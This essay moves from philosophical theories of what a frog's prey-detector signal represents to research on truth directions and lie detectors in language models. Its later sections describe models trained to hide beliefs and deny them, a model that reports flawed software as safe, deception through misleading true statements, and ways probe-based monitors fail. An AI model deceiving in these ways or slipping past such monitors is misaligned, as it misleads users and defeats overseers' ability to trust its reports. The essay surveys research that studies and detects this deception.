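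The table shows when the signal that starts a snap would be right or wrong under four proposed contents.

| What happens | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Anything that sets off the signal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly passes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| An edible beetle passes | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| A black disc passes on a magnet | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
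| An electrode sets off the signal | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The frog snaps in all four cases, and the causal facts are the same in every column. Baker and colleagues note that if representing something only means carrying information about it, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. The frog's signal would then represent the coming snap as well as the fly.

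Fodor's own solution was that errors depend on correct uses. On this view, a horse sets off the "dog" state only because dogs do, while dogs would still set it off if horses didn't. But flies set off the frog's signal only because they are small, dark and moving. If all flies turned white, black discs would still set it off. So Fodor's rule seems to support the reading "small dark moving thing", on which a frog that snaps at a disc has made no mistake.

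### What the detector detects and what the eater needs

Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a state in a network represents: its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other states. Theories about what the frog's prey detector represents differ in much the same way, with evolution in place of training.

Fred Dretske kept the idea of information but added function. A fuel gauge carries information about the amount of fuel in the tank and the tank's weight, but its function is to indicate only the amount of fuel. A gauge with a jammed needle still has that function, so it can be wrong. Living things have no designer, so most theories of this kind derive functions from history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories take a part's function to be roughly what selection favoured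 it for doing. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Dretske also allowed learning to create functions.

To apply this to the frog, we would want to know which correlation gave the signal control over the snap. In toads, that control seems not to come from learning, because Ewert reports that they prefer wormlike objects straight after metamorphosis, before they have caught anything. The preference is absent in tadpoles, which eat plants, and is stronger in common toads than in water frogs. This is good evidence that the preference evolved for hunting on land, but it doesn't settle what the signal represents. Small dark moving things were usually food where the animals' ancestors lived, so the signal indicated both.

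In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories like Dretske's face a persistent tension between giving a state a definite content and allowing it to be wrong. The frog's signal illustrates this tension. If the signal's function is to indicate only what it indicated most reliably, its content is "small dark moving thing", and it is correct when the black disc triggers it. If its function is to indicate food, the signal is wrong about the disc, but then we need a reason to choose "food" over "fly" or "insect". PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to theories based on function.

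Ruth Millikan asks what has to be true for the systems that use the signal to do their job. The tongue, throat and stomach benefit the frog only if the thing it catches is food, so on her view the signal means "food". The relevant evidence is therefore what the signal goes on to affect. The route from T5.2 cells to the jaw and tongue supports Millikan's reading. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* also supports it, because it reports that the sight of prey activates a feeding centre in the zebrafish brain even when the fish doesn't start to hunt. If the same signal also led males to approach mates, "food" would be a worse description. One difficulty is that for a snap to succeed, the food must also be within reach and not poisonous, and it isn't obvious why the content should leave these conditions out.

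Karen Neander instead determines the signal's content by what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives her answer as "a small dark moving thing", in contrast to the view that the content is food. According to another review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, her argument is that cognitive scientists already describe parts of the brain as having the function of carrying information, and a part with such a function can fail to perform it.

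The best evidence for Neander's view is how a toad's T5.2 cells respond to different stimuli, such as worms and antiworms. These cells receive no information about an object's nutritional value, so whether the object is food doesn't help explain how the toad picks out its prey. The view also allows for error. After damage to the pretectum, a toad's cells fire for objects they should ignore, and the signal is wrong. When a healthy frog snaps at a black disc, however, the signal is correct, and the frog is just unlucky that the disc isn't food.

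Ewert calls the T5.2 cells "prey detectors", which sounds closer to Millikan's view, but he defines prey as whatever toads try to catch. That includes a strip of cardboard, so a toad that snaps at cardboard hasn't misidentified anything in this sense of "prey".

Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about the frog's past, including that the signal spread because it helped frogs eat, and that it did so by responding to small dark moving things. They disagree about which of these facts determines what the signal represents, so learning more about evolution is unlikely to settle the matter.

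Nicholas Shea's theory gives more weight to success. Roughly, a state represents whatever best explains how the system came to succeed reliably at something, whether through evolution, learning or design. Frogs kept snapping at small dark things because those things fed them. Size and colour explain this success only because they went together with food, which suggests that the state represents "food", or perhaps "food at that spot". Evidence that the response persists or spreads when it brings food and fades when it doesn't would support this reading.

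Ewert describes something close to this. When toads repeatedly receive food from an experimenter's hand, they lose their preference for wormlike objects and start to respond to large moving ones as well. If researchers then inactivate a forebrain region involved in learning, the preference returns. The response stayed connected with food throughout the training, so "food" explains why it spread to the hand, while "wormlike thing" no longer describes what triggers it. Neander could reply that the content changed along with the response. The result is also better evidence about trained toads than about wild ones.

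A toad shown the same wormlike dummy again and again stops responding to it, though a dummy of the same size with different markings can bring the response back. Ewert classifies this as habituation, which results from repetition alone, so the toad probably isn't correcting a mistake by learning that the dummy isn't food. Researchers could check by letting some toads eat what they catch. If those toads stopped responding just as quickly, the lack of food would not be why the others stopped.

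### A frog with no past

Most of these theories make content depend on history. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, known as Swampman. A swamp frog created the same way would snap at flies, and every recording, lesion and stimulation would give the same result as in an ordinary frog. But it would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing, so on the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander its signal would have no function and no content, and the frog could not be mistaken about a black disc.

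Many people find this hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind, in which Swampman was the most important reason for rejecting theories of this kind. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* uses the words of Shakespeare's Shylock to express the intuition that Swampman has eyes, hands, organs, senses and passions like anyone else.

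One reply is to accept the conclusion and distrust the intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these theories are about the real nature of thoughts. People may recognize thoughts without knowing what makes them thoughts, just as they recognized water long before they knew what it was made of. The encyclopedia adds that many philosophers outside this tradition also think two physically identical people can have thoughts about different things if their surroundings or learning histories differ. This helps somewhat, but it is a bigger step to say that one of the two has no thoughts about anything.

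Landau and Keren report Shea's reply that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but soon acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it is still odd that the swamp frog's first snap is about nothing and a later one is about food, when the same mechanism may produce both. Another option is to stop basing content on the past, as Buckner's forward-looking theory does.

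Landau and Keren discuss Swampman because language models did not evolve either. On Shea's view this isn't a serious obstacle, since training can take the place of evolution. The closest artificial equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its weights derive from the training.

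If history matters, then even complete knowledge of how a frog works now leaves out some of the facts that determine what the signal represents. Those facts are still causal, but they are about why frogs have the signal, and no experiment on a living frog can change them.

### Content as a gloss or as a causal role

Some philosophers doubt that there is a single right answer. Frances Egan, whose view that content is a "gloss" came up in the dispute over logic gates, thinks that a computational explanation does not depend on content. Content connects the explanation to whatever the researcher wants to understand. A physiologist studying how the toad tells a worm from an antiworm can say the cells represent a shape moving lengthwise, while an ecologist studying how toads survive can say the same cells represent food. Neither description is wrong, and no further experiment is needed to decide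 between them.

In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that none of the informational or teleological accounts picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as we assume mental content to be. The frog case supports this, since proponents of several careful theories accept the same experiments but disagree about what the frog's detector represents. The gloss view also explains why "food" and "small dark moving thing" both seem reasonable. But on this view, whether a frog has made a mistake depends partly on who is asking, which may be acceptable for a frog but is harder to accept for a person who believes something false.

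Conceptual-role theorists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a state's meaning is its role, meaning what leads to it, what it leads to and how it combines with other states. A person's thoughts "that's a fly" and "that's food" have very different roles. The first might lead the person to close a window, and the second to reach for a fork. The frog has only one signal, and nothing in the frog treats flies and food differently. On this view, someone who knows the signal's whole role knows its whole meaning, and the choice between "fly" and "food" arises only because we describe the signal in English.

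Conceptual-role theory is the most direct challenge to the idea that causal knowledge leaves something out, and for the frog it is quite convincing. It has more trouble explaining error. After damage to a toad's pretectum, any moving object sets off the signal, so the signal has a new role. We could say it has kept its old meaning and is often wrong, or that it has a new meaning and is right. A conceptual-role theorist who says it is wrong has to treat the old role as the proper one, and the obvious reasons for doing so are about function and history. The role must also extend beyond the animal's body, because internal roles alone don't determine meaning. The same-or-different network had the same internal roles whether its inputs stood for faces or for judges' votes.

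### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Much of this argument assumes that a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a common requirement and explains error as a mismatch between a representation's target and its content. Suppose you glimpse a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat. The paper is the target and "cat" is the content, so you have misrepresented the paper. When a frog snaps at a black disc, the disc is the target, and whether the content matches it depends on which theory of content is right.

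Harding's third criterion, the possibility of error, follows this tradition. *Representation in large language models* rejects that criterion and gives four other conditions that are together sufficient for representation. A state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to use that information. Using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. The state must also play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

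The paper uses two examples about a map of Toronto to defend leaving out the possibility of error. In the first, the map shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation doesn't always lead to failure. In the second, a driver lines up the map's compass with south instead of north and reliably gets lost, so correct representation doesn't always lead to success either. On this basis, the paper claims that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

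These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But the first depends on most of the map being wrong, so the map does misrepresent the city. The example therefore counts against using misrepresentation alone to explain failure, not against the requirement that a map could be wrong. The paper also objects that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false. Harding could answer that although a belief must be true to count as knowledge, the same belief could have been false in other circumstances, just as a winning lottery ticket could have lost.

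The frog's case is a practical reason to keep the criterion. Its signal carries information about both food and small dark moving things, and the frog uses the signal in behaviour related to both. The robustness requirement slightly favours "small dark moving thing", because a frog in a pond full of black pellets would go on snapping but would no longer feed itself. But if beetles replaced the flies, feeding would continue too. The four conditions could therefore assign both contents to the same signal. A snap at a black disc would then be correct if the content is "small dark moving thing" and incorrect if it is "food". Anyone who asks whether the frog made a mistake has to choose between the two contents or explain why no choice is needed.

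## Truth directions in language models: true, likely or widely believed

Several research teams have found a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and some hope to use it to detect lies. But the direction may track what is likely to be written, what most people believe, or what a speaker would affirm in the context, rather than truth. These are hard to tell apart because the true statements in ordinary text are mostly also the ones that people believe and write down. The frog's signal raises a similar problem, since a fly is both food and a small dark moving thing. Researchers have a better chance of answering the question for a language model, because it may well have information about all of these properties and they can write sentences in which the properties differ. The frog's eye receives no information about whether an object is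 food.

### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model knows even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't use any information about which statements are true:

1. Researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
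2. They run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version, so that the answer word doesn't give the two groups away.
4. They train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no).

For each question, the training tries to minimize

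(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but make the second term 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 make it 0.0001. The formula doesn't indicate which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

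On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A direction learned from Amazon reviews worked about as well on other tasks (71.8%). When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented right answers that it didn't give, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted its output. They didn't test CCS on lying.

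### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple labelled statements and three sizes of the language model LLaMA-2. Their preferred probe just subtracts one average from another:

direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false ones

Directions transferred well between topics in the two larger models. Probes trained on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

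To find out whether these directions affect the model's answers, Marks and Tegmark gave it a statement about a Spanish word and had it continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) ÷ (D for true statements − D for false statements)

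An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if D were −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false statements after the shift, the effect would be 1.02 ÷ 1.2 = 0.85. In the table, 13B and 70B are model sizes of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear probe.

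| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

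The first three directions were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, yet their effects on the smaller model were very different.

The direction in the last row came from text that makes no factual claims and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word, but adding it still made the models call many false statements true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95). According to Lin and Liu, probing studies assume, among other things, that a change in behaviour reflects the concept being tested. Here the change would fit either "true" or "likely", so it doesn't show which of the two the direction represents. A direction can also change the output without being one that the model normally uses, as in GPT-2.

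Truth and likelihood are easier to tell apart in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. On negated statements, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words, and probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on such data. Truth probes trained on some negated statements did much better on new ones. So the models have a direction for something other than likelihood, though the evidence comes from reading the direction rather than changing it.

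### Statements on which the readings differ

Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why this is hard to avoid. Researchers need undisputed facts to label statements correctly, and these are also the facts that most people believe, textbooks contain and anyone can check online. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and still score highly.

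The table shows what four readings of the direction predict for five statements. "Likely" here means that the last word is a likely continuation.

| Statement and context | True | Likely | Widely believed | Affirmed in this context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is not in Australia", in an atlas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is not in France", in an atlas | No | Yes | No | No |
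| "People use only a tenth of their brains", in a neurology textbook | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "British law permits only one political party", from a Party member in a novel | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A well-known fact, like the first example, can't distinguish between any of the readings. The misconception can distinguish "widely believed" from "true", and the line of fiction can distinguish "affirmed in this context" from "true".

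How such directions arise in training doesn't clearly favour one reading. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text that grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. If function determines content, the direction might represent truth, or it might represent that the text is the accurate kind, since that is what helps the model predict what comes next.

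### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained with labels on six topics, such as animals and cities, were right 81% to 83% of the time when tested on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time. Ignoring the word "not" completely would have made them right on roughly 18%, so the negation apparently changed some of their answers, but not enough of them. Training on all the original facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

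CCS did even worse, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. It still satisfied its training formula almost perfectly, because it separated the two sentences in each pair by whether they contained the word "not". In one layer, it gave an average probability of 0.99 to sentences without a negation and 0.01 to sentences with one.

A better way of hiding the word might fix this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone could never identify truth, because the probabilities of "this is true and commonly believed" and of its denial also add up to 1. They add that even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are correct and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions, and he won't invest based on them.

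### Four standards for attributing a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), then proposed four standards for calling a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the state should mostly be true on questions where they expect the model to know the answer. This matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

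Coherence means that the readings should fit together when a sentence is negated, rephrased or combined with another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Such tests could sometimes also reveal that a direction tracks what most people believe rather than what is true. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so a direction that tracked majority opinion could classify each claim as true but their conjunction as false. This would work only with disputed claims, which researchers usually leave out.

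Uniformity requires a single method of reading the model's beliefs to work across topics. This is partly to help researchers, who could then read the model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. A model could track truth in different ways for different topics and fail this standard, at least until someone found a method that covered them all.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps choose the newspaper. This test is more demanding than getting the model to write "TRUE", because a direction for "affirm this" would also control that output. Researchers also need to know what the model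 is trying to do, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion, the possibility of error, redundant here because anything that represents truth could give a claim the wrong truth value. This assumes that the state represents truth. If it instead represents "affirmed in this context", it is correct when it marks a false statement by a character in a novel as affirmed, which is the disjunction problem again.

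### Layers, harder statements and instructions

Later work has found that truth probes can transfer more broadly, and has clarified the limits. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements generalize well, including to question answering. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that generalization depends heavily on the layer. They measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on such sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones, which means they almost always ranked the false statement higher. Probes trained on the same sentences in the middle and later layers worked on both kinds.

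Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar reversal in early layers. They suggested that these layers might represent a close association, such as the one between Beijing and China. Such an association makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false. This can't fully explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who used some of the last layers of their model.

Counting caused a different failure, one of uniformity. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had much of the information about the longer lists, but in a different direction. Arithmetic probes also became much less accurate when the sums had more than one step.

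Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. This may be because the model is preparing an answer, so the new direction may be closer to "say yes" than to "true".

Two-class probes are also weak in that they must label a statement true or false even if the model represents it as neither. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

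### Flat-earthers, wizards and square brackets

Role-play directly tests the last row of the table of statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models, including the recent Gemma 4 31B, adopt 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, a wizard from Harry Potter and a medieval physician. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist answered that the government had faked the Moon landing, though as an ordinary assistant it had answered that the landing was real. The team kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly.

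A probe could succeed on these answers just by detecting the persona's instructions. The team therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed. To find out what the probes were detecting, they built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with another property.

| Rival to truth | How the test separates them |
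|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier answers in the prompt are wrong because a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes more likely |
| The persona's belief | The persona privately holds a false belief, which it may or may not state |
| Compliance | The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "[11]" follows the instruction and "(13)" doesn't |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The team's linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best under the personas. The team trained it on elementary facts, including examples in which the answers conflict with an instruction. The earlier probes were also linear, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the type of probe.

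None of the three tests separates truth from popular belief, because the true answers are also widely believed, for example that the Moon landing was real. A fourth test using common misconceptions would be useful, as long as the ordinary assistant reliably rejects them.

It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite when making it, and they allow that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. A probe that tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail by the first definition but might be right by the second.

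### Lies that a model learned in training

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were probes on activations, one of them applied after a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. The third used the probabilities of the model's answers, and the fourth was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. On lies that researchers had prompted, all four did better with more capable models. Marks and Tegmark had also found that probes generalized better in larger models, so larger models do seem to separate true from false more cleanly, at least for simple facts and prompted lies.

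Lies that models were trained to tell were much harder to detect. The team trained 13 models to hide something, using the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. One type of model learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and wrote "allée", the feminine form. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. This is good evidence of a belief by the standard of use, because the same information guides a task other than answering questions about gender.

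On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the detectors based on activations and answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The follow-up probe did best of the three. The detector that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Such selection is hard to avoid, since proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Without such proof, we can't tell whether a model that learned to call the sky green has come to believe it or is repeating a trained response.

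How much these failures matter depends on the detector's purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. A detector can fulfil the weak hope even if researchers are wrong about what its direction represents, because a direction that tracks general misbehaviour may still help an auditor find problems. The strong hope requires them to be right about what it represents. Suppose a model has found a flaw in software that everyone else considers safe, but reports that the software is safe. The report is likely wording, widely believed and fits the context, so only a monitor that tracks what the model takes to be true would flag it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well beyond current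 methods, while the weak hope remains plausible.

Even a perfect reading of which statements a model represents as true would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, someone who broke a vase in the morning could answer a question about it by truthfully saying "I was out all afternoon", and a detector of false statements would not flag the answer.
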